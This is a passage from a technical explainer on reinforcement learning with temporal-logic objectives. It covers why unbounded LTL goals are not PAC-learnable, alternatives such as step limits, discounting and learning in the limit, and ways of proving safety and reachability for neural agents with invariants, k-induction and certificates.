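| 0.000000001 | about 2.3 billion |

The third row is lower than 3 million because a learner that has seen no exit still guesses right half the time.

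Every row has three states and two actions, so for fixed ε and δ the guarantee would need a single number N that works for every row. But for any N, there is a p small enough that N isn't sufficient. Allowing N to grow faster than a polynomial wouldn't help, because the quantities it may depend on are the same in every row.

"Never enter the trap" fails for the same reason. The agent leaves g with probability 1, so it avoids q forever exactly when it reaches h, except on paths whose total probability is zero.

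### Why a step limit repairs both objectives

With p = 0.000001 and a limit of 100 steps, the right action reaches h in time with probability 0.0001 and the wrong one with probability 0. For "stay out of the trap for 100 steps", the probabilities are 1 and 0.9999. In both cases the wrong action lowers the probability of success by about 0.0001, so if the user has asked for ε = 0.01, the learner may return either policy. Over an unlimited future, the wrong action lowers that probability by 1.

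A larger p makes the mistake more serious but also easier to avoid. The loss over 100 steps is at most 100p, so it can exceed 0.01 only if p is greater than 0.0001, and then 30,000 tries give at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing an exit. Since a smaller p keeps the loss within 0.01, 30,000 tries are enough for every p. For a limit of k steps, the same calculation gives k·ln(1/δ)/ε tries, which does not depend on the transition probabilities.

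For the general proof, Yang and colleagues build an MDP whose states also record the past information needed to evaluate the formula. The agent receives a reward if its path satisfies the formula, which can always be decided within H steps. Learning to satisfy the formula is then an ordinary reward problem of fixed length. PAC algorithms already exist for such problems, and the proof uses a 2019 bound on the number of samples they require.

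A fixed number of steps, H, limits the effect of errors in the learner's estimates. Suppose that, for every state and action, the learner's estimate of the probability of moving to any set of next states is off by at most η. Over H steps, these errors change a policy's estimated success probability by at most Hη. With H = 100 and η = 0.00005, that is 0.005, so the policy that looks best has a success probability within 0.01 of the true best. The learner may have poor estimates for states that are hard to reach, but the agent is also unlikely to reach them within H steps. Without a step limit, mistaking a transition probability of 0.000001 for 0 can change the estimated chance of success from 1 to 0.

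### From two formulas to every unbounded formula

To extend the impossibility to all non-finitary formulas, Yang and colleagues look for infinite paths they call uncommittable. Such a path eventually repeats the same labels forever, but after any number of repetitions, a different continuation would reverse the verdict. For G ¬hole, a path that is always safe is uncommittable because the agent could still fall into a hole at any time. For F goal, a path that never reaches the goal is uncommittable because the agent could still reach it.

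Every formula outside the guarantee class has an uncommittable path that satisfies it, and every formula outside the safety class has an uncommittable path that violates it. A formula in both classes is finitary, so a non-finitary formula is outside at least one of them and has at least one uncommittable path. The labels on that path can be attached to the two environments. For the pendulum's F G up, the engineer labels g and h "up" and q "down". A path that ends in h satisfies the formula and one that ends in q violates it, so learning F G up is exactly as hard here as learning to reach h. The same argument works for formulas with longer patterns, with chains of states replacing g, h and q.

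Yang and colleagues also tested published learning algorithms for LTL on two tasks. The first was the pair of environments above, with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the second came from an earlier case study. On the first task, they gave each algorithm between 10 and 100,000 transitions and estimated how often it returned a policy within 0.1 of the best. For every p, this frequency rose from 0 to 1 as the number of transitions increased, but the rise took more transitions when p was smaller.

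The paper describes the required number of transitions as growing exponentially. Since p fell by a constant factor from each setting to the next, growth proportional to 1/p would also look exponential across the settings. The lower bound implies at least that much growth. Only the proof establishes that every algorithm must fail, but the experiments show that the required number of transitions already depends on p at ordinary probabilities such as 0.001. An engineer who doesn't know p therefore can't tell from the number of transitions whether training has gone on long enough.

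### Why discounting is no free substitute

PAC algorithms exist for discounted reward even though its horizon is infinite. An engineer could therefore give the agent a reward of 1 on arrival and discount it, so that arriving at step k is worth γ^k, but no single γ is close enough to 1 for every environment. In the earlier example with a safe route of 20 steps, the agent took the risky route with γ = 0.9 but would have taken the safe one with γ = 0.99.

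Suppose a quick action reaches the goal at the next step with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the agent unable to ever reach it. A slow action takes the agent to a waiting state, from which it reaches the goal with probability r > 0 at every step. The slow action is better for reachability because the agent eventually reaches the goal with probability 1.

| γ | r | Discounted value of quick | Discounted value of patient | Preferred action |
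|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.891 | 0.493 | quick |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 0.900 | 0.990 | patient |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.900 | 0.500 | quick |

The patient action has the higher discounted value only if (1 − γ)/γ is less than r/9. To choose γ correctly, the engineer would need to know r, which is one of the transition probabilities the agent is supposed to learn. Some algorithms for LTL use more elaborate discounting and return an optimal policy once the discount factors are close enough to 1. According to Yang and colleagues, how close they must be also depends on the transition probabilities.

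Alur and colleagues prove that no translation from reachability to discounted reward preserves the best policies in all environments, even if the reward depends on the agent's entire history. Their proof starts with an environment in which one action certainly reaches the goal and the other leaves the agent waiting for ever. Any correct reward must give the first action a higher value, by some margin.

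Because of discounting, the rewards after some step t add up to at most half of this margin. The proof now changes the probabilities slightly. The first action gets a very small chance of failing, and the waiting state gets a chance of leading to the goal, small enough that the agent almost certainly spends the first t steps waiting. These changes hardly affect the discounted values, so the first action still has the higher one. But the second action now reaches the goal with probability 1 and the first doesn't, so an agent that maximises the reward chooses the wrong action.

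This proof covers translations that leave the MDP's states and actions unchanged. Alur and colleagues also consider translations that alter the MDP and show that none of them can turn every nearly optimal policy for the discounted reward into a nearly optimal one for reachability or safety.

### Objectives that give less weight to the distant future

A discounted temporal logic builds the discount into the meaning of the formula. Geometric LTL, which Littman and others proposed in 2017, gives each temporal operator a random time limit drawn from a geometric distribution. Suppose the limit on "eventually goal" expires with probability 0.01 at each step. An agent that arrives at step k is in time with probability 0.99^k, the same value that discounting gives with γ = 0.99. Early arrival therefore scores higher again, and an agent maximizing this objective would choose the quick action over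 the patient one with r = 0.01.

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) gives a general condition that covers such objectives. An objective here is a function that assigns a score to every infinite path. The objective is uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is a horizon H such that any two paths with the same first H entries have scores within ε of each other. Every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable.

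A score is uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is an H such that any two paths that agree for the first H steps have scores that differ by less than ε. For a discounted arrival reward with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, H = 459 is enough, because any later arrival is worth less than 0.01. The score for F goal is 1 if the path reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. Two paths can agree for any number of steps and still score 0 and 1, so no H works. If the only possible scores are 0 and 1, uniform continuity means that the first H steps settle the score for some fixed H, which is the definition of a finitary property.

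The proof cuts each path off at a suitable H and again applies a PAC algorithm for problems of fixed length. But the algorithm needs the value of H, and knowing that H exists isn't enough to find it. The second result therefore requires the objective to be computable, meaning that a program can approximate the score to any precision after reading finitely many entries of the path. The algorithm can find H for any such objective.

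Yang and colleagues apply their conditions to three objectives from the literature whose learnability was unknown, and show that all three are PAC-learnable. The objectives are geometric LTL, an objective with discount factors that depend on the agent's history, and reward machines, which are automata that assign rewards based on what has happened so far.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The 2023 definition also doesn't require the number of samples to be polynomial, which matters because an arbitrary objective may depend on the whole history. With three states and two actions, there are about 10^357 sequences of 459 state-action pairs, so a learner that treated each one separately would never finish. A proof that an objective is learnable in this sense therefore doesn't mean it can be learned in practice.

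### What extra knowledge makes possible

If the engineer knows the minimum transition probability p_min, the two-environment argument no longer works, because p can't be arbitrarily small. After enough tries without an exit, one can conclude with a known risk of error that there is none, as in statistical model checking.

Palasamudram and colleagues list other quantities that make a PAC guarantee possible. One is a mixing time, roughly how long the agent must run before its average results settle near their long-run values. Another is the expected number of steps to the target. In the two environments above, the agent takes 1/p steps on average to leave g, so an upper limit on this time is again a lower limit on p. Each assumption excludes the environments in which the decisive event is too rare to observe. An engineer may be able to justify one of these assumptions from the physics of a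 machine, but the learner can't check it from its own data.

Instead of guaranteeing a fixed precision, an algorithm can also run for a given time and return a policy with a bound on how far that policy is from optimal, as one method from 2019 does. Yang and colleagues point out that this bound may be 1, which gives no information about the policy.

Bayesian methods replace the fixed limit with a belief about which transition probabilities are likely. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026), the agent's state contains its position, its belief about the environment and its progress through an automaton for the formula. The agent plans by simulating possible futures in environments drawn from its belief, so it can take into account that an action may be useful for what it reveals. If a simulation reaches an automaton state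 from which the formula can no longer become true, the planner ends the simulation and gives that future a value of 0.

In discrete environments, the agent updates its belief by counting transitions. Suppose the agent in g starts by giving equal weight to staying, moving to h and moving to q, worth one observation each. After trying an action a million times without leaving g, it gives h and q a probability of 1 in 1,000,003 each. This describes its uncertainty correctly, but h and q remain equally likely, so the agent still has to guess.

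Hau and Abate report that their method satisfied formulas more often, and from fewer samples, than methods that don't learn a model. They also used the model to reduce violations during training. These are experimental results for approximate planning, and they don't give a guarantee for every environment.

### Learning in the limit

A weaker guarantee is possible without any knowledge of the probabilities. An algorithm learns in the limit if it keeps producing policies and, with probability 1, their success probabilities approach the best possible. The user then knows that the policies will eventually be good but can't tell whether the current one is. In the two environments, a simple algorithm learns in the limit: it guesses until it sees an exit, then always recommends the right action. If p = 0.000001, there is a 37 per cent chance that it still hasn't seen an exit after a million tries.

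*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) proved that this is possible for every LTL formula. It replaces discounting with the limit-average reward, which is the average reward per step over an infinite run. For reachability, the engineer can give the agent a reward of 1 at every step after its first visit to the goal. The average is then 1 if the agent ever reaches the goal, however late, and 0 if it doesn't.

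Other formulas require more memory. One example is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. A reward that depends only on the current transition can't express this, because a single visit doesn't affect an infinite average, so a car that never stops gets the same average as one that stops once. A reward machine that counts visits and gives a reward of 1 per step while the count is exactly one solves the problem.

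For formulas such as G F base, the machine also has to learn which parts of the environment the agent can stay in forever. An end component is a set of states, with certain actions in each, that let the agent stay in the set forever and get from any state in it to any other. The machine of Le and colleagues records every transition the agent has seen. It gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent is in an end component that satisfies the formula according to this record, and takes a designated action in each state. If the agent deviates, the rewards stop until it discovers a new transition.

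If the record is incomplete, the machine may give reward for staying in a region that has an undiscovered exit. But an agent that keeps using the same actions there will eventually take the exit with probability 1, and reward received before then doesn't affect the long-run average. No policy's average reward is therefore higher than its probability of satisfying the formula, and some policy's average equals the best possible probability. So a policy within ε of the best average is also within ε of the best probability.

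The remaining task is to learn a policy with the best average reward. In round k, the algorithm runs a PAC method for discounted reward with γ = 1 − 1/k, a permitted error of 1/k and a failure probability of 1/k². These failure probabilities have a finite sum (about 1.64), so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. Le and colleagues prove that from some round onwards, every successful round returns a policy with the best average reward.

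That round may come very late. With r = 0.0001, the quick action has a higher discounted value than the patient one until about round 90,000. The machine can also be very large, because it needs a state for every possible record of transitions. For the car, which has two locations and two actions, the definition allows about 100 million states, although a run visits only a few of them. If the engineer knows which transitions are possible, even without their probabilities, a machine about the size of the formula's automaton is enough.

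### Guessing the minimum probability

Palasamudram and colleagues learn reachability without converting it into rewards. PAC learning is possible when p_min is known, so their algorithm guesses smaller and smaller values for it. In stage k, the algorithm assumes that p_min is at least 1/2^k and aims for an error of at most 1/2^k with a failure probability of 1/2^k.

In each stage, the algorithm simulates the agent, counts the transitions and computes cautious estimates of their probabilities. It merges each end component into a single state, since the agent can move freely within it. It then uses value iteration to compute a lower and an upper bound on the probability of reaching the target, and extracts a policy.

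In the early stages, the guess may be wrong. With p = 0.000001, the algorithm assumes at stage 5 that no transition is rarer than 1/32. If the allowed risk of error is 5 per cent, it treats g as a region with no way out after trying each action 95 times without leaving. By stage 20, the assumed minimum is below 0.000001, and the algorithm needs about 3.1 million tries of each action to reach the same conclusion.

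Once the guess is low enough, each stage gives a valid PAC guarantee. The permitted error eventually shrinks below the gap between the best policy and the next best. This gap is positive because the algorithm considers only policies without memory or randomness, and a finite MDP has finitely many of them. From then on, any policy within the permitted error of the optimum must be optimal. The failure probabilities add up to 1, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages return a policy that isn't optimal.

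Le and colleagues' 2024 theorem already guarantees that all policies are optimal from some round onwards. Palasamudram and colleagues describe it as proving only that the policies get ever closer to optimal, and present their own result as stronger. The staged algorithm adds an explanation of when the policies become optimal, in terms of p_min and the gap between policies. Le and colleagues also published no implementation.

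The worst-case bounds are impractical even for small problems. For an MDP the size of the nine-tile lake, with slip probabilities in thirds, the general lower bound on the gap is about 10^−61, and the permitted error doesn't get that small until stage 205. The number of simulations is also a problem, because in stage 2 the proof guarantees only a 1 in 69 billion chance that a simulation includes the rarest transition, even if the agent always explores at random. The real gap and chance may be far larger, but the proof has to cover every MDP of that size.

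The implementation therefore departs from the theory in several places. Palasamudram and colleagues ran it on nine standard benchmarks, with ten trials each and a limit of 36 hours. In the median case, the learned policy reached its final success probability at stage 2. On a benchmark in which philosophers compete for forks, the bounds didn't begin to converge until around stage 16. A user who doesn't know the true model can judge a policy only by the bounds, so the algorithm may have a perfect policy long before the user can confirm it.

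### Learning reachability without a model

The algorithms of Le and colleagues and of Palasamudram and colleagues estimate the environment's transition probabilities. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, present Quasar, which they describe as the first algorithm to learn reachability in the limit without estimating these probabilities. For each state-action pair, Quasar stores an estimate of the probability of reaching the target after taking that action. After each step, it moves this estimate towards the highest estimate at the next state. Target states have a fixed value of 1, and other final states have a fixed value of 0.

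This is ordinary Q-learning without the discount factor. In the usual proof that Q-learning converges, the discount makes errors shrink with every update. Chang and Bansal instead use T, the longest expected time until a run ends over all starting states and policies. If errors are weighted by the expected time remaining from each state, an exact update shrinks the largest weighted error to at most 1 − 1/T times its previous value. The learner doesn't need to know T.

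The proof requires T to be finite, so the agent must not be able to avoid the final states for ever. Chang and Bansal therefore exclude MDPs with end components among the non-final states. Without this restriction, learning can fail. For example, suppose the agent can either wait where it is or try an action that reaches the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails for good. If the first try succeeds, the agent's estimate of the probability that trying reaches the goal becomes 1. If the agent then waits once, its estimate for waiting also becomes 1, because it can still try afterwards. Later failures lower the estimate for trying to about 0.5, but the estimate for waiting stays at 1 because it is updated from the highest estimate in the same state, which is now its own. The learned policy then waits for ever and never reaches the goal.

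Merging each end component into a single state removes this problem, so Chang and Bansal consider the restriction a building block for the general case. But merging requires knowing which transitions are possible, and a learner without a model doesn't know this. Chang and Bansal name the extension to arbitrary MDPs as the most pressing next step.

The restriction doesn't restore a finite-time guarantee either. The two environments with the goal and the trap satisfy it, because both actions leave g with probability p. In both, T is 1/p, so with p = 0.000001 an exact update may shrink the weighted error by only one part in a million.

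Chang and Bansal compared Quasar with the staged algorithm on nine benchmarks, after merging the end components in three of them. The better version of Quasar replays each finished run backwards, so that the result reaches the starting state in a single pass. On every benchmark, its final estimate of the best success probability was closer to the true value than the staged algorithm's. The staged algorithm kept its error below 0.01 on only two benchmarks, after 28 million and 930 million samples. Quasar needed 5 million and 7 million on those two.

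These figures exaggerate the difference. The best probability is 1 on six of the benchmarks, and Quasar's estimate for the starting state becomes 1 after the first successful run, whether or not its policy is good. On one of the six, the agent chose its actions at random and still reached the goal in every run. On a seventh benchmark, the true value is 0.00002 and Quasar's final error is also 0.00002, as it would be if the estimate had stayed at its initial value of 0. The comparison also measures the staged algorithm by the midpoint of its cautious bounds rather than the quality of its policies.

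The other two benchmarks are more informative because their true values are 0.551 and 0.5. Quasar needed about 10,000 samples on the first and 10 million on the second to keep its error below 0.01. The staged algorithm didn't achieve this on either benchmark within 36 hours.

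## How can an unbounded property still be proved for a particular agent?

A check of k steps can disprove "the agent is never in a hole" by finding the agent in a hole, and it can prove "every path eventually reaches the goal" by showing that every path does so within k steps. On its own, it can't prove the first property or disprove the second, because the agent may still fall in or reach the goal after step k. No algorithm can settle these remaining cases for every neural agent, but for many particular agents there is a finite argument that covers every future step, and a solver can check it.

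Hosseini and colleagues list what three methods can do: a check of all paths up to a fixed depth, a search for a lasso (a path that returns to an earlier state), and an inductive invariant (a set of states that the system never leaves). Their list includes the operator "release", written ψ R φ, which requires φ to hold up to and including the first moment ψ holds, or forever if ψ never does. For example, a door must stay locked up to and including the moment someone enters the code.

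| Formula | Fixed-depth check | Lasso | Inductive invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| G φ (always) | can refute | no use | can prove |
| F φ (eventually) | can prove | can refute | can refute |
| ψ U φ (until) | can prove or refute | can refute | can refute |
| ψ R φ (release) | can prove or refute | can refute | can prove |

"Can" means that the method succeeds for some systems and returns "unknown" for others. The lasso entry for "release" is redundant because a finite path is enough to show any violation of such a formula.

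None of the three methods can prove "eventually" unless one deadline holds for every path. The vehicle in the earlier example, which drives one metre closer to its base at each step, has no such deadline. Proving that it always arrives requires a ranking function, described below.

### Sets that no step leaves

An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains every initial state, and no step of the system leads out of it. If the set also contains no unsafe state, the system is safe forever, because every path starts inside the set and every step keeps it there.

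On the frozen lake, tiles 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9 form such a set. The policy's table lists 20 possible moves from these tiles, and none leads to the holes at 3 and 7. So G ¬hole is true of every path, and checking these 20 entries is enough to prove it.

Often the safe states don't form an invariant. Suppose a car is d metres from a wall and moves at v metres per step, where v is a whole number. At each step it travels v metres and then lowers its speed by 1, until it stops. Starting with d = 10 and v = 3, the car is 7 and then 5 metres from the wall, and it stops safely at 4. But the set of all states with d ≥ 1 is not an invariant, because it includes d = 1 with v = 3, from which the car crashes at the next step. The car never reaches this state, but a check of single steps can't exclude it.

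A stronger condition, that d − v(v + 1)/2 is at least 1, does exclude it. The car needs v + (v − 1) + … + 1 = v(v + 1)/2 metres to stop. In each step, a moving car gets v metres closer to the wall and its stopping distance also shrinks by v metres, so the difference stays the same. It starts at 10 − 6 = 4, so the condition always holds. Finding a condition like this is usually the hard part of the proof, and checking it is much easier.

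A set can also be useful if paths leave it and come back. Suppose every path from the initial set is safe for k steps and is in that set again at step k. The same argument then applies from step k to 2k, from 2k to 3k and so on, so the system is safe forever.

In the earlier example, a point rotates by 45 degrees at each step. If it starts in the square with corners at (±1, ±1), it is at most 1.41 from the centre along each axis after one step and back in the square after two. A two-step check therefore proves that neither coordinate ever exceeds 1.5. The tool has to analyse the two steps together, because if it enclosed the possible positions in a box after each step, it could not show that the point returns to the square.

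Another way to use several steps is k-induction, which Mary Sheeran, Satnam Singh and Gunnar Stålmarck proposed for hardware in 2000. It has two parts:

- The first k states of every path are safe.
- Whenever k states in a row are safe, wherever they start, every possible next state is safe too.

Suppose the car's speed can never exceed 3. The longest run of safe states before a crash has three states, in which the car is 6 metres from the wall at speed 3, then 3 metres away, then 1 metre away. After four safe states in a row the car has stopped, so it can't crash at the next step. With k = 4, k-induction therefore proves that the car never hits the wall, without anyone having to work out the stopping distance. Without a speed limit the method fails for every k, because a fast enough car could pass through k safe states and then crash.

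### Searching for an invariant

In these examples a person supplied the set, but Hosseini and colleagues search for one automatically, from two directions. One search is the test for new states mentioned earlier. It follows the system from its initial states until a step adds no new states, which gives the smallest invariant.

The other search starts with the whole state space. It computes where the system could be one step after starting in any state, then two steps after, and so on. These sets can only shrink. If all states in the set for step t are safe, and all paths from the initial states are safe before step t, the system is safe forever. Hosseini and colleagues call the result a maximal invariant.

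The printed procedure runs its first safety test after one step, so an engineer has to test the initial states separately.

Either search can fail, even on a simple system. In the earlier example with one number x, x starts between 0 and 0.5, and each step moves it either to 1 or halfway to 1. After t halfway moves, x lies between 1 − 1/2^t and 1 − 1/2^(t+1). Each halfway move produces new values, so the search from the initial states never ends.

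The search from the whole space may do better. If the state space runs from 0 to 1, x is at least 0.5 after one step from any state. For a start between 0.45 and 0.5, this proves that x always stays above 0.4. But if the state space runs from 0 to 2 and the requirement is x ≤ 1, neither search finds a proof, although one can check by hand that the interval from 0 to 1 is an invariant. The search from the whole space never eliminates values above 1, because the neuron outputs 0 for them and they never change.

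Gross and Spieker credit *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) with the first technique for proving that a neural policy keeps a system safe indefinitely. The technique encloses the reachable states in template polyhedra, whose faces point in directions that the engineer fixes in advance. An MILP solver then computes how far out each face has to be. The technique assumes that the agent has finitely many actions, according to *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023).

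The rotating point shows why the choice of directions matters. With four faces, the template is the upright box from before, which keeps growing. Eight faces, all 1.41 from the centre, form a regular octagon that contains the starting square. A rotation by 45 degrees maps this octagon onto itself, so it is an invariant.

### An experiment with a balancing pole

Hosseini and colleagues tested their search on three recurrent agents for the cart-and-pole task. The pole starts upright with the cart in the centre. The cart must stay within 1 unit of the centre forever, and the pole's angle must stay below a limit. They tried four angle limits, with a maximum search depth of 9 and a maximum time of 10,000 seconds per check.

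| Agent | 4.5° | 6° | 9° | 18° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 16 units | violated | violated | violated | violated |
| One layer of 32 units | proved in 41 s | out of time | stopped after 7,571 s | out of time |
| Two layers of 16 units | proved in 10 s | proved in 5 s | proved in 9 s | proved in 12 s |

The search found each of the smallest agent's violations in less than 3 seconds. So a property can be proved or a violation found quickly, and the size of the network doesn't determine how long either takes.

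A pole that never leans more than 4.5 degrees never leans more than 18 either, so the proof for the 32-unit agent at 4.5 degrees should also prove the properties in its other three checks. But the check at 9 degrees stopped at depth 8, before the limit, and the paper marks no invariant for it. If it stopped because it found a violation, that would contradict the proof at 4.5 degrees.

For the two-layer agent, the proofs at 4.5, 6 and 9 degrees came from the whole-space search at depth 1. The printed procedure can produce a proof there only if every state in the state space meets the requirement. But the paper's state space includes cart positions from −4.8 to 4.8, and the requirement limits the position to 1, so the experiment must have used a smaller state space or a different test. The printed formula also limits the angle on one side only, so a pole that falls the other way would satisfy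 it as long as the cart stays near the centre.

### Checking a given set for a larger network

Zhou and Tripakis's method checks whether any step leads out of a candidate set, which the user has to find. Even this one-step check is difficult for a large network, because general-purpose solvers can't handle so many neurons and specialised network verifiers can't express how the environment responds.

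The method therefore first uses a network verifier to compute bounds on the actions the agent may take in a region of the candidate set. A general solver then checks whether the environment keeps the system inside the set for every action within those bounds. If the result is inconclusive, the method halves the region along each dimension and repeats the check on each part.

We can test the interval from −1 to 1 as a candidate invariant for the earlier system, which halves x at each step, with a = −x/2 and next state x + a. Over the whole interval, the bounds allow a next state as high as 1.5, so the check is inconclusive. We can then split the interval at 0 and check each half. For x between 0 and 1, a lies between −0.5 and 0, so the next state lies between −0.5 and 1. By symmetry, for x between −1 and 0, the next state lies between −1 and 0.5. Both ranges are inside the candidate interval,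 so x stays between −1 and 1 for ever. Proving an invariant requires checking only one step, so the error can't build up as it did when the bounds were applied step after step.

In the experiments, an object moves through a two-dimensional maze, and the network sets the size and direction of each move. The object starts in a small square and must stay in a safe rectangle. The candidate is a slightly smaller rectangle inside the safe one. The table compares this method with giving the whole problem to the solver Z3, with a one-hour time limit.

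| Hidden layers | Z3 alone | Divided check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 32 neurons | 52 s | 0.7 s | proved |
| 2 × 56 | 1,204 s | 0.4 s | proved |
| 2 × 64 | over 3,600 s | 0.8 s | proved |
| 2 × 128 | over 3,600 s | 2.2 s | candidate fails |
| 2 × 512 | over 3,600 s | 3.0 s | proved |
| 2 × 1,024 | over 3,600 s | 1.9 s | proved |

In a second version, an unknown factor between 0.5 and 1 scales each move, so there are infinitely many possible next states. Zhou and Tripakis retrained all the networks for this version, and the candidate passed for each network in at most 5.2 seconds.

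The largest network has 2,048 hidden neurons, compared with 64 for the frozen-lake agent. But the state has only two variables, which keeps the number of parts low. Each cut produces four parts in two dimensions and would produce 1,024 in ten. The user also has to come up with the rectangle, and Zhou and Tripakis leave the automatic search for candidates to future work.

For the network with 2 × 128 neurons, the method found a region of the candidate where every state leaves the candidate at the next step. This doesn't show that the agent is unsafe, because the object may never enter that region, and if it does, it may land in the strip between the candidate and the edge of the safe rectangle. A proof using a different candidate might still succeed.

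### Agents with memory

If an agent has a memory, the invariant has to cover the memory too. In 2023, Hosseini and Lomuscio proposed an algorithm for recurrent agents that checks whether the required region C is itself closed. It computes a set of actions that the agent might take while its observations come from C. An MILP solver then checks whether any of these actions can lead from a state in C to a state outside it.

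This can fail on a safe system because it pairs states with actions that the agent takes only in other states. In the halving example, it pairs x = 1 with a = 0.5, which the agent takes only at x = −1. The result is 1.5, so the check fails.

A positive answer from Hosseini and Lomuscio's algorithm is guaranteed to be correct only if the action set allows for everything the memory may contain. They claim that a positive answer is always correct, but the printed algorithm doesn't check this condition. Suppose the memory adds up all the observed states, the action equals the memory, and the environment moves to 0.5 + ReLU(a − 2). Let C be the interval from 0 to 1. Read literally, the algorithm lets the memory range from 0 to 1, computes that the action is at most 2, and reports that the state always stays in C. But if the system starts at 0.5 with an empty memory, the memory grows by 0.5 per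 step at first, and the state reaches 2, outside C, at step 6. The 2025 method by Hosseini and colleagues avoids this problem by treating the memory as part of the state.

### Refuting "eventually" with a loop

Refuting AF goal ("every path eventually reaches the goal") requires an infinite path that never reaches the goal, such as a lasso. On the frozen lake, the step from tile 1 to itself is such a lasso.

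With real-valued states, a path may never reach its target and never repeat a state. In the system that moves x either to 1 or halfway to 1, a path that starts at 0 and always takes the half move goes through 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, without ever reaching 1. The property "every path eventually has x ≥ 1" is therefore false. No lasso can show this, because x increases at every step until it reaches 1. An inductive invariant can't show it either, because it would have to contain all the paths, and some of them reach 1.

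The proof here can use a set in which every state has at least one next state inside the set. Researchers who study program termination call this a recurrent set. The numbers from 0 up to but not including 1 form one, because the half move always stays among them. A path can therefore stay in the set for ever, although other paths leave it.

Hosseini and colleagues correctly describe a lasso in their text as a single path that visits the same state twice, but their printed algorithm tests a weaker condition. For each number of steps, it computes the set of states the system can be in without having reached the target, and it reports a lasso as soon as two of these sets overlap.

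Suppose the initial states are 0 and 1, each step adds 1, and the target is x ≥ 3. Every path reaches the target within three steps. The states after one step are 1 and 2, and 1 is also an initial state, so the printed test would report a violation that doesn't exist. The path from 0 reaches 1 after one step and the path from 1 starts there, but neither path visits 1 twice.

A single initial state doesn't solve the problem if the environment is non-deterministic, because two branches can pass through the same state at different times. A correct test encodes the whole path in one MILP and requires the path's last state, including the agent's memory, to equal an earlier one.

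The difference could affect the experiments on "eventually", in which a pendulum must at some point swing up to within a given distance of the top. The pendulum has many possible initial states because its starting position is uncertain, so any refutation is reliable only if the code used the stricter test. A proof that the pendulum reaches that range wouldn't be affected, because it comes from the fixed-depth check.

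These checks were much slower than the ones for the pole. For an agent with 20 recurrent units, each took between 2,156 and 6,903 seconds and searched 19 or 20 steps ahead. For an agent with two layers of 10 units, three of the four checks timed out after 10,000 seconds.

### Certificates

A certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state. If the number satisfies certain conditions at each step, a property of the whole future follows. The table lists four common types, where ε is a fixed positive number.

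| Certificate | Requirements | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier function B | B ≤ 0 at initial states and B > 0 at unsafe states; from a state with B ≤ 0, every next state has B ≤ 0 | The system is never unsafe |
| Ranking function V | V ≥ 0 everywhere; outside the target, V falls by at least ε whatever the next state is | Every path reaches the target within V(start)/ε steps |
| Supermartingale for safety, B | B ≥ 0 everywhere and B ≥ 1 at unsafe states; from a safe state, the average of B at the next step is no higher than B now | The probability of ever being unsafe is at most B(start) |
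| Ranking supermartingale V | V ≥ 0 everywhere; outside the target, the average of V at the next step is lower by at least ε | The system reaches the target with probability 1, after V(start)/ε steps on average at most |

A barrier function B is another way to write an inductive invariant, as the set of states where B ≤ 0. For the car, we can use B = 1 + v(v + 1)/2 − d, which starts at −3 and never changes, but would be at least 1 at the wall. Writing the set this way lets a computer adjust the function's coefficients until the conditions hold, and allows the set to have a curved boundary.

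Prajna and Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates in 2004 for systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches. For the continuous part, the condition applies to the rate of change of B, so the proof also covers the moments between two decisions. Such a check would catch the aircraft that briefly dipped below 100 feet between two safe readings. Zhou and Tripakis mention that some researchers construct barrier certificates to verify a finished neural controller, while others use them during design so that the controller is safe from the start.

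A ranking function can prove "eventually" when no single deadline exists. For the vehicle that drives towards its base, V is the distance in metres and ε is 1. The proof gives each starting point its own deadline, so the starting distance can be arbitrarily large.

V has to fall by a fixed amount at each step. Otherwise it could keep shrinking without ever reaching 0, as the remaining distance 1 − x does in the system that moves x halfway to 1. On the frozen lake, no ranking function exists for the goal because the agent can stay on tile 1, and V would then have to fall even though the tile hasn't changed.

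If each of the three moves on the lake has probability 1/3, the average numbers of steps to the goal, calculated earlier, form a ranking supermartingale. They are 16.5 from tile 1, 15 from tiles 2 and 4, 10.5 from tile 5, 6.75 from tiles 6 and 8, and 0 at the goal. From tile 1, for example, the average after one step is (16.5 + 15 + 15)/3 = 15.5, which is 1 less than at tile 1.

The numbers don't have to be exact. The values 20, 18, 12 and 8 for the same groups of tiles also meet the requirement, with ε = 2/3. They still prove that the agent arrives with probability 1, but they give a looser limit of 30 steps on average, when the true average is 16.5.

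The same certificate can also prove that the agent keeps returning to the goal, tile 9. The condition holds on all six tiles without a hole or the goal, and the agent always stays on these six tiles or the goal. Whenever it slips off the goal, it therefore returns with probability 1, so G F goal has probability 1.

As an example of safety in a random environment, suppose a drone rises by one metre at each step with probability 2/3 and otherwise sinks by one metre. In a non-deterministic model, "the drone never touches the ground" is false, because the drone could sink at every step. To use the probabilities, let B be (1/2)^h at height h. The average value of B after the next step is (2/3)(1/2)^(h+1) + (1/3)(1/2)^(h−1) = (1/2)^h, the same as its current value. Since B is never negative and equals 1 at the ground, a drone that starts at 10 metres has a probability of at most (1/2)^10, or 1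 in 1,024, of ever touching the ground.

A condition on single steps is enough here because the average of B can't rise from one step to the next. If each run stops when it becomes unsafe, the average of B after n steps is still at most B(start). B is at least 1 on every stopped run, so the share of stopped runs can't exceed B(start), for any n. The drone's certificate also remains valid if the probability of rising is higher than 2/3, even if it varies from step to step, so an engineer needs only a lower limit on that probability.

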